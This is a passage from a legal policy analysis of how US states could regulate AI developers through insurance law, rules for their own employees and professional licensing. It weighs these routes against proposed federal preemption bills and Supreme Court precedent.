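Congress can narrow this protection at any time, and in 2021 it removed most of health insurers' exemption from antitrust law. But some Republicans in Washington defend state insurance regulation. The *Business of Insurance Regulatory Reform Act of 2025*, a bill from Representative Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, would require courts to read federal consumer-finance law broadly in favour of state insurance regulators. Insurance departments also get most of their money from industry fees and assessments, so a funding threat like the one to Missouri's broadband money would put less pressure on them.

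### What counts as the business of insurance

Blue Shield of Texas let its policyholders buy prescription drugs for $2 at pharmacies that had signed an agreement with it. Pharmacies that had not signed sued under antitrust law, and Blue Shield argued that the agreements were part of the business of insurance. In *Group Life & Health v. Royal Drug* (1979), the Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, because the agreements cut the insurer's costs without spreading policyholders' risk and the pharmacies were not insurers.

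*Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982) turned that reasoning into a test. An insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' bills were reasonable, and the Court held that this was not the business of insurance either. It asked three questions about the practice, none of them decisive alone:

1. Does it transfer or spread a policyholder's risk?
2. Is it an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder?
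3. Is it limited to companies within the insurance industry?

Both cases concerned the antitrust exemption, which courts read narrowly. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), by five votes to four, that the clause protecting state laws is broader. When an insurer in Ohio failed, state law ranked the federal government's claims fifth, while a federal statute ranked them first. The Court upheld Ohio's ranking so far as it protected policyholders, because paying their claims is the purpose of insurance, but not where it put employees and ordinary creditors ahead of the United States. A court can therefore divide an AI insurance statute and keep only the provisions that serve policyholders.

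Federal law can also operate alongside state insurance law. Humana had promised to pay 80 per cent of its policyholders' hospital bills, but it secretly negotiated discounts for itself, so policyholders paid more than their 20 per cent share. The policyholders sued under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, which allows triple damages. Although Nevada's insurance law had its own remedies, the U.S. Supreme Court (1999) unanimously let the federal suit proceed in *Humana v. Forsyth* because RICO did not contradict Nevada law, frustrate its policy or interfere with its administration. A federal duty to audit frontier models would likewise apply even if a state insurance rule also required tests.

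### How the protection fails

Congress can remove the protection that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state insurance laws with very few words. A 1916 federal statute let national banks in small towns sell insurance, and Florida later barred most banks from doing so. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal statute specifically related to insurance and so overrode Florida's law, even though the statute had no express preemption clause. None of the main AI preemption texts mentions insurance supervision, but one phrase added late in negotiations could change that. A clause overriding state AI laws "notwithstanding any other provision of law" would be a harder case, because a developer could argue that Congress meant to set aside McCarran-Ferguson as well.

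The president can sometimes displace state insurance law without Congress. In 1999 California ordered insurers to disclose the policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could collect on unpaid policies. Insurers that did not comply would lose their licences. The Clinton administration negotiated agreements with Germany and other governments to settle such claims voluntarily. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) the Supreme Court struck down California's law, five to four, because it conflicted with this foreign policy. The McCarran-Ferguson Act did not save the law, because the act limits what courts may infer from acts of Congress and does not deal with foreign policy. If the United States agreed with other governments on a common way to test frontier models, a state insurance rule that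 undermined the agreement could fail for the same reason.

Congress can also preserve state insurance regulation while exempting companies that pay their own losses. ERISA, the 1974 law on employee benefits, preempts state laws that relate to benefit plans. Its saving clause preserves state insurance law, but its "deemer" clause forbids states to treat a benefit plan as an insurer. In *FMC v. Holliday* (1990), FMC, which paid its employees' health costs itself, sought repayment from the settlement of an employee's daughter hurt in a car crash. Pennsylvania barred health plans from recovering their costs from accident settlements. The Court held that the state could not apply this rule to FMC's plan, although it could have applied it to an insurer that sold cover to an employer. ERISA does not apply to AI liability, but a similar clause in an AI statute would keep developers that pay their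 own losses outside most insurance regulation, as they are now.

Two federal laws also let developers avoid some state insurance rules. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 lets businesses with similar liability risks form their own insurer, called a risk retention group. The state that charters the group is its main regulator, and other states may do little more than tax it and police how it handles claims. If several developers formed a group in Vermont, an Illinois rule on the content of AI insurance policies would not bind it. Companies that licensed insurers turn down can buy cover from insurers without a state licence, and a 2010 statute gives only the buyer's home state authority over the sale. California therefore has most of the power over these sales to AI developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

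The First Amendment also limits how states can use their power over insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped covering gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed because an official may not coerce a private company into punishing someone else's speech.

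A commissioner could tell insurers to hold more capital against AI losses, but could not press them to drop a developer for lobbying against the state's AI laws. Pressing insurers over a developer's safety practices is legally safer because it concerns conduct, but it becomes risky if the commissioner objects to the opinions a chatbot expresses.

### Rules on insurers' own models

Insurers use AI to set prices, choose customers and process claims. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write model rules, adopted a bulletin telling insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI and to vet the vendors that supply it. About half the states have issued the bulletin. Ten insurers signed up for a 2026 pilot of a tool for examining insurers' AI, over objections from trade groups, according to Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026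 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The NAIC has moved more slowly on legislation. In 2025 it asked for views on a possible model law and received 33 written responses, according to its minutes (NAIC, 2025).

The commissioners also want information directly from vendors. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* describes a December 2025 draft that would require vendors to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their models. By March 2026, the working group was considering industry comments that could narrow this requirement, according to the firm's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). The registry would not be a licence, and insurers would still have to check vendors themselves, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

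The 1945 Act could matter most for these rules. Section 121 of the June 2026 House draft would bar state laws on the development of any AI model, however small. If a state required an insurer to test its pricing model for bias before using it, the insurer could argue that section 121 barred the requirement. The state would probably win by answering that pricing is the core of the business of insurance and that section 121 does not specifically relate to insurance.

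A state has a weaker case for regulating a vendor that sells models to insurers than for regulating the insurers themselves. The vendor resembles the pharmacies in *Royal Drug*, which did business with an insurer but were not insurers. But states have long licensed the organisations that draft standard policies and collect loss data for insurers, so regulating suppliers is not new to insurance law. A state would be safest if it barred insurers from using unregistered models and did not penalise the vendor.

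The rule would still do little to change how frontier developers work. The draft covers vendors whose products directly affect consumers, but the working group had not yet settled who counts as a vendor when the NAIC (2025) circulated its meeting papers. If a software company builds a claims assistant on a frontier model, a regulator may register only the software company. Insurance regulators also want to know whether a model treats customers fairly and what data it uses, and they have no particular reason to ask whether it can help someone attack a power grid.

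### Policies that exclude AI losses

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered many AI losses without having priced them. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that insurers discovered in ordinary policies a decade or two ago. The worry is that AI can repeat one mistake many times. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes a run of defective products, leading to thousands of claims instead of one.

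The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
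- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a trained model able to create content or responses. This could be so broad that a company might lose cover for an injury because an engineer had used a chatbot to draft part of the product's manual. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November, exclusions were spreading through professional as well as general liability policies, and most clients had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

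Insurers that want to use AI exclusions generally have to file them with state regulators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of those filed so far, but a commissioner could refuse to approve one. Deciding what a policy may leave out is plainly regulation of the business of insurance, and no AI preemption text so far would take this power away from the states.

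However, insurers might stop or restrict sales if a commissioner forced them to keep unlimited AI risk in every policy. California has required home insurers to offer earthquake cover since 1985. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake caused far larger losses than they had expected, most of the market stopped or restricted sales of home insurance, and the state had to set up its own earthquake insurer. A milder rule would allow the AI exclusion only if the insurer offered to sell the cover back at a separate price. Buyers would then know what they lacked, and insurers could charge less to those who tested their systems.

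Either rule would bind insurers and, through them, the businesses that use AI, but it would affect frontier developers only indirectly. A hospital that could not insure its chatbot might ask the developer to accept liability by contract or to produce a test report for the insurer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can usually refuse such requests because they hold more than 80 per cent of the market for supplying models to businesses, according to Trout and colleagues. This concentration also makes insurers want to exclude failures of the underlying model from coverage, because one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

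### How far developers insure themselves

Some insurers now sell cover written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. It found that insurers specialise, for instance in models whose performance declines over time, in false answers or in deepfake fraud. The clearest new problem for insurability was dependence on a few large models. The study relied on insurers' public statements, and a product page that mentions false answers does not guarantee that the insurer will pay a claim.

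The sums are small beside what a developer could owe:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Highest limit on standalone AI policies, mid-2026 |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's cover for new AI risks in 2025 (disputed) |
| $1 billion | Property damage that counts as catastrophic under the state frontier laws |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors |
| About $20 billion | The most that one company could hope to insure commercially |

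*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the $20 billion estimate. According to Insurance Journal (2025), one person told the Financial Times that OpenAI's cover was well below $300 million, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses. Even $300 million is less than three days of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said the industry lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

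Developers have therefore turned to their own money. OpenAI discussed using investors' funds to create a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover itself, according to PYMNTS. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that Anthropic was already paying part of its settlement from its own resources. Alphabet and Microsoft have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and can absorb most claims without an insurer.

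Trout thought in 2025 that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt the smaller AI companies, except possibly Anthropic, because it could raise more money. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $2 billion, but it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This growth weakens the argument that the largest developers need insurers to pay their victims, at least for claims of about $20 billion. It also weakens the argument that insurers would supervise them, since a policy that pays at most $50 million gives such a company little reason to accept conditions it dislikes.

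### A duty to carry cover

A state could require AI developers to carry insurance, as nearly every state requires of drivers. Trout recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic harm that would push a few large developers towards one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers could not meet the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company, because it provides no outside supervision. In their 2026 report, Trout and colleagues again suggest a mutual for frontier developers, with catastrophe bonds and government support for the largest losses. No state appears to have adopted such a mandate for AI.

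The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 would probably protect only part of a state law requiring AI developers to carry insurance. Rules on what an AI policy must contain, or how much capital the insurer must hold, regulate insurance, but a requirement that a developer buy the policy regulates the developer, just as a compulsory motor insurance law regulates drivers. A court that followed *Fabe* could protect the rules for insurers but leave the duty to buy open to preemption.

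A state requirement that developers carry insurance might survive the current bills. Section 121 allows state rules on activities after deployment, so a state could require insurance from the day a developer releases a model. The FRONTIER Act's list of forbidden subjects does not mention insurance. A developer challenging the requirement would have to argue that it obstructed the federal scheme.

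A state would find it harder to bar captive insurers and similar arrangements. The Liability Risk Retention Act lets a state that requires proof of cover for a licence or permit decide which kinds of insurer it will accept, including whether a risk retention group counts. But section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring approval to develop or release a model, so a state might have no permit to attach that condition to. Developers could then satisfy the insurance mandate with a risk retention group that they owned and another state supervised.

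### Would insurers police safety?

The case for insurers as private regulators is that they profit from reducing risk. The Institute for Law & AI argues that lower risk lets them charge less and win customers, and that once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money. Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its standards later entered building codes. One standard covers a device that cuts the power when wiring sparks, which codes began to require in 1999. US home fires from electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other changes in housing and wiring must account for some of the fall.

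Insurance can also make people more careless, because someone else pays. Trout judges it by whether the insurer's supervision outweighs that effect, which he expects mainly for catastrophes that harm bystanders. Customers already punish a developer whose product fails them, but they do little about disasters that harm strangers, and founders racing for market share tend to underestimate that risk.

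Insurers are least willing to cover catastrophic losses. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which overlap heavily with the harms that state frontier laws define as catastrophic. Without intervention, insurers would supervise ordinary errors, which customers already discourage to some extent, but not the risks where supervision could help most. Trout accepts this and concludes that the benefit of insurance depends on a carefully designed mandate.

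Trout sets out counterexamples from critics of the idea. Some insurers underpriced risk to win market share or failed to coordinate with one another, and others encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Cyber insurers have also had reason to hide what they learn. After a breach, lawyers may keep an investigation's findings quiet so that they cannot be used as evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to have the same problem.

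Claims data can also lag behind AI's capabilities, since it can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. They propose that insurers rely less on past losses and more on regular performance tests and attempts to break the system. Trout, who wrote the 2025 article and is the lead author of the 2026 report, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market and maintains one of the four standards that the report compares. The report discloses this.

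Insurers could plausibly make hospitals and retailers more careful with AI, because those businesses have losses often enough for insurers to study. The claim that insurers would do the same for the training of frontier models rests mostly on analogy. Electrical insurers could learn from thousands of similar fires, but an insurer of frontier developers would have a handful of customers and few if any catastrophes to learn from, so it would have to judge risk almost entirely by tests that someone else designed.

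### Testing and reporting as a condition of cover

A state that wanted independent tests every six months and prompt incident reports could put both into its insurance code:

> An insurer may not issue liability cover to a large frontier developer unless the policy requires the developer to let a tester with no financial interest in the developer examine each covered model every six months, to share the results with the insurer, and to notify the insurer of any serious incident within 72 hours.

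On its face, the rule binds only the insurer. It sets terms between an insurer and its policyholder, and the tests help the insurer judge the risk it is taking on, so the state has good answers to the *Pireno* questions. A developer would reply that the rule's real purpose is to regulate AI, and that reply would be strong if the policy excluded the harms the tests look for. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is no use to an insurer whose policy would never pay for a biological attack. The state should therefore require tests only for losses that the policy covers, or make insurers cover catastrophic losses and accept that fewer of them will sell policies.

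If a court treated the rule as insurance law, the FRONTIER Act would not displace the testing condition, even though section 9 bars states from imposing outside audits on developers. The reporting condition might not need that protection, because section 9 concerns reports to government bodies and the developer would be reporting to a private company. The commissioner could then collect figures on AI losses from insurers, as the NAIC already does for cyber insurance. Those figures would help regulators follow the market but would reach the state too late to help in an emergency.

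A developer can avoid the rule by not buying the policy. It could pay its own losses, set up a captive insurer in a friendly state or join a risk retention group. States other than its home state would also have little control over a policy it bought from an unlicensed insurer in London. To stop developers from paying their own losses, the state would have to require them to carry insurance. Developers would then have to buy a policy that required audits, and a court could reasonably conclude that the state had ordered the audits itself, which section 9 forbids.

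Smaller companies that build products on frontier models are easier for states to reach through insurance, because many cannot pay their own losses and their business customers often insist on proof of insurance. A condition on their policies would require their products to be tested twice a year. But the testers would have the same limited access as testers under a state contract, and could learn little about developers' unreleased models.

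## State employees and licensed professions

A state can tell caseworkers, doctors and therapists how to use an AI developer's product, and those rules bind the workers rather than the developer. The developer cannot prevent such rules, though it can avoid a state's insurance rules by not buying insurance.

States have three such powers, which are easy to confuse because one doctor can be subject to all of them. A state hospital can tell its doctors which chatbots to use because it employs them. The state medical board can set conditions for every doctor in the state, including those the state doesn't employ, because doctors need its licence to practise. The state can also require hospitals, pharmacies and some other businesses to get permission before they open.

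| The state acts as | Whom it binds | Main penalty | Effect on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Its own staff | Discipline or dismissal | May lose the state as a customer |
| Licensor of professionals | Doctors, therapists, lawyers and others, in public or private work | Loss of the right to practise | May lose customers in the profession |
| Licensor of businesses | Companies that need state permission to operate | Loss of that permission | Small, unless the state licenses developers themselves |

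### Rules for the state's own staff

In January 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state agencies to ban Chinese AI apps from state-issued devices. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* presents the order as protection against data harvesting by the Chinese Communist Party. Virginia, New York, Iowa and other states barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government networks, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) reports that Abbott added to the list of prohibited AI, software and hardware a year after his first order.

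A governor can issue such a ban quickly. Tennessee banned an AI agent called Manus on the day it launched. The announcement from the governor's office, *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025), described Manus as owned by Alibaba, but a start-up called Butterfly Effect had built it. The mistake probably made no legal difference, because an employer needs little justification for its choice of office software.

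State employees have few grounds to object. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. In 2023 a federal judge upheld Texas's ban on TikTok on state devices and networks, even for public university professors who wanted to study the app. The National Labor Relations Act, which preempted Wisconsin's blacklist, does not cover states as employers, so it does not stop a state from bargaining with its employees' unions over AI.

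The anti-commandeering doctrine would make it hard for Congress to forbid these rules. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that state laws on police use of AI face no preemption risk, because the December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework both exempt a state's own use of AI, and the framework mentions law enforcement by name. But neither document binds Congress.

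Laws on police use of AI are easier to defend by what they regulate than by the FRONTIER Act's exception for state governments. Since January 2026, California has required officers to disclose when AI helped write a police report, name the tool and keep the first AI draft. The exception names only "State governments", so it might not protect this rule for local police. But the rule would not need the exception, because the Act bars only new duties on developers and this duty falls on officers.

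Washington State went further with its 2020 law on facial recognition. An agency that uses the technology must require the supplier to allow independent tests of its accuracy and of differences in performance between groups of people. If valid tests find unfair differences, the supplier has 90 days to put a plan in place to reduce them. Few existing laws come closer to requiring regular outside testing of AI. Although the law governs what police and other agencies may use, it also requires companies that want those agencies as customers to fix their products.

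#### New York's two retreats

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, lost most of its force without any federal intervention. The act barred agencies from using software to decide on unemployment benefits or child care assistance without ongoing human oversight, and required them to publish assessments of their systems, according to ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI*.

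Neither requirement took effect. In February 2025 Hochul signed an amendment that removed both, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports. The amendment instead required agencies to publish a list of the software they use for decisions on hiring, pay and dismissal. It also required the state to keep a public inventory of AI systems that affect people's safety, welfare or rights, including those used in policing and health care.

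The legislature then brought back impact assessments in a second law, which Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07599*. Eight weeks later she signed another amendment, which repealed the new law's article on automated decisions (New York State Senate, 2026). New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soften it afterwards.

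Protections for government employees survived both rounds. Agencies may not use AI to dismiss staff, cut their hours or take over their existing duties, and the 2026 amendment extended these limits to local governments, school districts and public universities. The protections for state staff expire in July 2028. The Empire Center criticized the original Act as an early Christmas present for the public employee unions. Later changes support that view, since the protections for benefit claimants disappeared while those for staff grew.

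#### Why these rules last but reach little

A state rule for staff is hard for the federal government to displace because it covers only the state's own workforce. That limited reach also makes it a weak way to influence a developer. DeepSeek, for example, does not seem to have changed how it handles data in response to some American civil servants losing access to it at work. The remaining provisions of the LOADinG Act require nothing of companies that train AI models.

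These rules affect the developer mainly as a supplier. In February 2026, Massachusetts announced that it would be the first state to deploy ChatGPT across its executive branch (Office of the Massachusetts Governor, *Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026). The state can tell executive branch employees what they may type into ChatGPT and when a person must check its answers. If the state wants OpenAI to do something, it has to put that in the contract.

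### The power to license professionals

In 1882, West Virginia began requiring doctors to hold a certificate from the state board of health. To get one, an applicant needed either a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years' practice in the state, or a passing score on the board's examination. Frank Dent had practised only since 1876, and the board did not consider his college reputable. He kept treating patients without a certificate, and a court fined him $50.

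In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Frank Dent's conviction for practicing medicine without a state certificate. The Court held that a state may protect the public from ignorant or fraudulent practitioners if its requirements relate to the profession and applicants can meet them through reasonable study. The decision remains the basis of occupational licensing, and a rule that doctors must understand the AI they rely on would fit easily within it.

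The Court has also been reluctant to read federal statutes as taking this power away. In 1994 Oregon voters approved a law that allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who asked for them. In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that this was not legitimate medicine and that doctors who did it could lose their federal permission to prescribe controlled drugs. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) the Court ruled against the federal government, six to three. It reasoned that Congress wrote the federal drug statute to stop doctors from becoming drug dealers and expected states to go on regulating medicine generally.

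Under the reasoning of *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a federal agency could not easily use a vague AI statute to decide how doctors may use chatbots. But that decision interpreted a statute, so it does not limit what Congress can do. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that Congress could ban home-grown marijuana that California let patients use on a doctor's recommendation.

A federal licence can also override a state licensing requirement. The US Patent Office had registered Alexander Sperry, who was not a lawyer, to prepare patent applications. Florida's bar tried to stop him from doing so in Tampa, but in *Sperry v. Florida* (1963) the Court unanimously ruled for him. If Congress authorised a federal agency to approve AI systems to diagnose patients or draft legal documents, a company with that approval could cite *Sperry* against a state board that accused it of practising without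 a licence.

A licensing board's membership can also expose it to antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent dozens of letters telling non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law applied to such a board unless the state actively supervised it. Psychologists who used their board to drive out AI competitors would run the same risk, and the FTC has already proposed a policy hostile to some state AI laws. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing the rule into a statute and having a state department enforce it.

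### AI therapy after *Chiles*

In August 2025, Illinois enacted a law that allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, including therapy through AI. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and, with more conditions, for notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. The state's department for professional regulation can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

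Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier, with penalties of up to $15,000. It bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, and from offering one they have specifically programmed to provide it. Under the law, therapists may use AI only for administrative support.

These laws concern products that are already available, so neither House bill would clearly displace them. The 2025 moratorium probably would have suspended their rules on AI but left in place the general rule that a therapist needs a licence.

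The First Amendment is a more immediate threat. The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) by eight votes to one. The case concerned a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Counsellors who broke it risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts refused to block the ban because they treated it as regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

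The Supreme Court held that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech, which a state cannot turn into conduct by calling it treatment. It also held that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it let her support a client through a gender transition but not help one who wanted to identify with his or her birth sex. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, which had not applied strict enough scrutiny. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the ruling obstructed the states' long-established power to regulate medical care that professionals deliver through speech.

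Lawyers disagree about how far this weakens licensing. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* contends that *Chiles* dramatically shrinks the power of governments and professions to limit what practitioners say. That is plausible for rules about advice. But the Court also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with practitioners' qualifications, and the Illinois law mostly governs who may provide therapy, regardless of their opinions. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law that restricts speech based on its content but not its viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question".

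An AI company challenging Illinois would still have a serious argument that the law regulates speech based on its content, because whether a chatbot's conversation counts as therapy depends on what it says. The Court noted that the first state law to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, which makes it hard to claim a long tradition of restricting who may counsel. Illinois could answer that it does not ban any idea, that a licensed human can say everything the chatbot would have said, and that a chatbot has no training and no licence that could be revoked. The state's case looks strong on what therapists may delegate to software but less certain on what companies may offer directly to the public.

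Rules against misrepresentation are legally safer, because a false claim that a chatbot is a qualified therapist has little constitutional protection. A California law, in force since January 2026, lets the state's health licensing boards act against developers and others whose AI uses titles or phrases that imply a healthcare licence. The law applies directly to developers, but only to make them change how a product describes itself.

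Disclosure requirements are also safer, because *Chiles* kept the more lenient test for laws that require factual, uncontroversial information in commercial dealings. An Illinois bill would require anyone licensed by the state's professional regulator to tell paying clients when they are interacting with AI and why. The bill had not advanced past introduction by 1 May, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

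These laws have little effect on frontier developers. Someone who describes a panic attack to a general-purpose chatbot may get something very like therapy, but the developer can say that it never offered therapy.

### How Arizona used a licensing exception

States could use licensing to regulate AI developers themselves if Congress wrote a preemption law with an exception for licensing laws. Congress put such an exception into immigration law, and Arizona relied on it to pass a law under which employers that knowingly hire unauthorized workers can lose their business licenses.

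In 1986 Congress made it illegal to knowingly employ people without permission to work in the United States. It also barred states from imposing civil or criminal sanctions on those employers "other than through licensing and similar laws". States that had fined such employers could no longer do so.

Arizona responded in 2007 with a law that let courts suspend or revoke the licences of businesses that knowingly employed unauthorised workers. For a first knowing violation, a court would order the employer to dismiss the workers and report its new hires every quarter for three years, and could suspend its licences for up to ten business days. For a second knowing violation at the same site during those three years, the court would permanently revoke the licences for that site. The law defined a licence as almost any state permission to operate a business, including a company's articles of incorporation.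 It also required employers to use E-Verify, a federal system for checking workers' status that Congress had left voluntary.

The US Chamber of Commerce sued before Arizona had brought a case against anyone, and lost five to three in the Supreme Court's *Chamber of Commerce of United States of America v. Whiting* (2011). Chief Justice John Roberts started from the plain words of the exception. He reasoned that Arizona's law was a licensing law because it took away licences, even though it never granted any. Even if articles of incorporation were not licences, he wrote, the rules on them were at least "similar" to licensing laws.

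The Chamber also argued that such harsh penalties upset a balance Congress had struck. Roberts replied that Congress had divided penalties between itself and the states by kind, not by size. Arizona had also followed the federal law closely. It borrowed the federal definition of an unauthorised worker, gave employers the same defence for good-faith checks, and allowed its courts to consider only the federal government's finding about a worker's status. Only four justices supported this part of the opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas, the fifth vote, agreed with the reading of the exception and with the result.

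Three members of the Supreme Court dissented. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, pointed out that an employer's second intentional violation carried a penalty of at most $6,500 under federal law, while under Arizona's the employer would lose its right to do business. He thought Congress had meant to preserve the licensing of firms that recruit workers, such as farm labour contractors. He asked why a state that could call a corporate charter an employment licence could not do the same with a driver's licence or a dog licence. South Carolina had already deemed every private employer to hold an "employment license" that the state could take away. On this reading, the licensing exception could leave little of the federal preemption rule in force. Sotomayor would have allowed states to revoke licences only after a final federal finding that the employer had broken the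 law.

### Could a state license AI developers?

None of the main AI preemption texts has an exception like this one. The FRONTIER Act points the other way, since its ban on outside audits also covers any registration or approval a state might require before a developer releases a model. But exceptions change during negotiations, and one for licensing could sound harmless. Suppose the final statute included this sentence:

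> No State may impose a civil or criminal penalty on a developer of AI models, other than through licensing and similar laws.

A state would argue that *Whiting* allows it to require a licence to develop or sell frontier models, make independent tests every six months a condition of the licence, and revoke the licence of a developer that refused them. If the state had no such licence, it could deem every developer to hold one, as South Carolina did with employers, or revoke the business registration of a developer that refused the tests. Five justices held in 2011 that this kind of sanction falls within these words, and Congress would have chosen the words knowing how the Court had read them.

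The developer's best reply is that Arizona's law took licences only from employers that had broken federal hiring law, while this state would be adding a rule of its own. A developer could pass every federal test and still lose its licence for failing to commission the test the state requires. If Congress had set its own testing schedule, a court could well find a conflict, as the Supreme Court did over airbags in *Geier*.

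Illinois lost a similar case in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992). The state licensed workers at hazardous waste sites and required them to complete 40 hours of training, arguing that the rules protected the public as well as the workers. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal workplace safety law preempted the rules even though they were a form of occupational licensing. That law had no exception for licensing, however, so a state relying on the licensing exception above would start from a better position.

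A state could therefore probably use the exception to suspend a developer that the federal government had found in breach of federal law, but it would be much less likely to succeed in imposing its own testing standard. The power to suspend would still be considerable for California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters and could not easily leave. Most other states would have few licences to revoke, because the Commerce Clause generally prevents a state from requiring a licence for purely interstate trade, and an out-of-state company that serves customers over the internet would claim to be doing only that. Developers would also object that requiring a licence to release a system that produces text is a prior restraint on speech, and courts have not resolved that question.

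### A doctor at a state hospital

Suppose a psychiatrist at a state hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records and suggest diagnoses. The state wants regular tests and prompt reports, so the hospital gives its staff this instruction:

> Use an AI model in patient care only if an independent tester has examined it within the past six months. Tell the hospital within 72 hours if a model's output seriously harms a patient or nearly does.

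The hospital has a strong legal position as an employer because the rule imposes duties only on the doctor, not on the developer. Both House bills leave the state free to regulate how its staff use a model that is already on the market, and the FRONTIER Act would also protect the rule through its exception for state use. The hospital can commission the test itself through the ordinary interface if the developer's terms allow it. If they do not, the doctor has to work without the model, and the developer loses one hospital as a customer.

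The hospital is most vulnerable to federal control through the federal money it receives. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) the Supreme Court let the federal government require hospitals that take Medicare and Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. Federal health officials might likewise require hospitals to accept federally approved AI without further state tests. But the Court relied on a statute that lets those officials protect patients' health and safety, and a rule against extra testing would be harder to justify under that statute.

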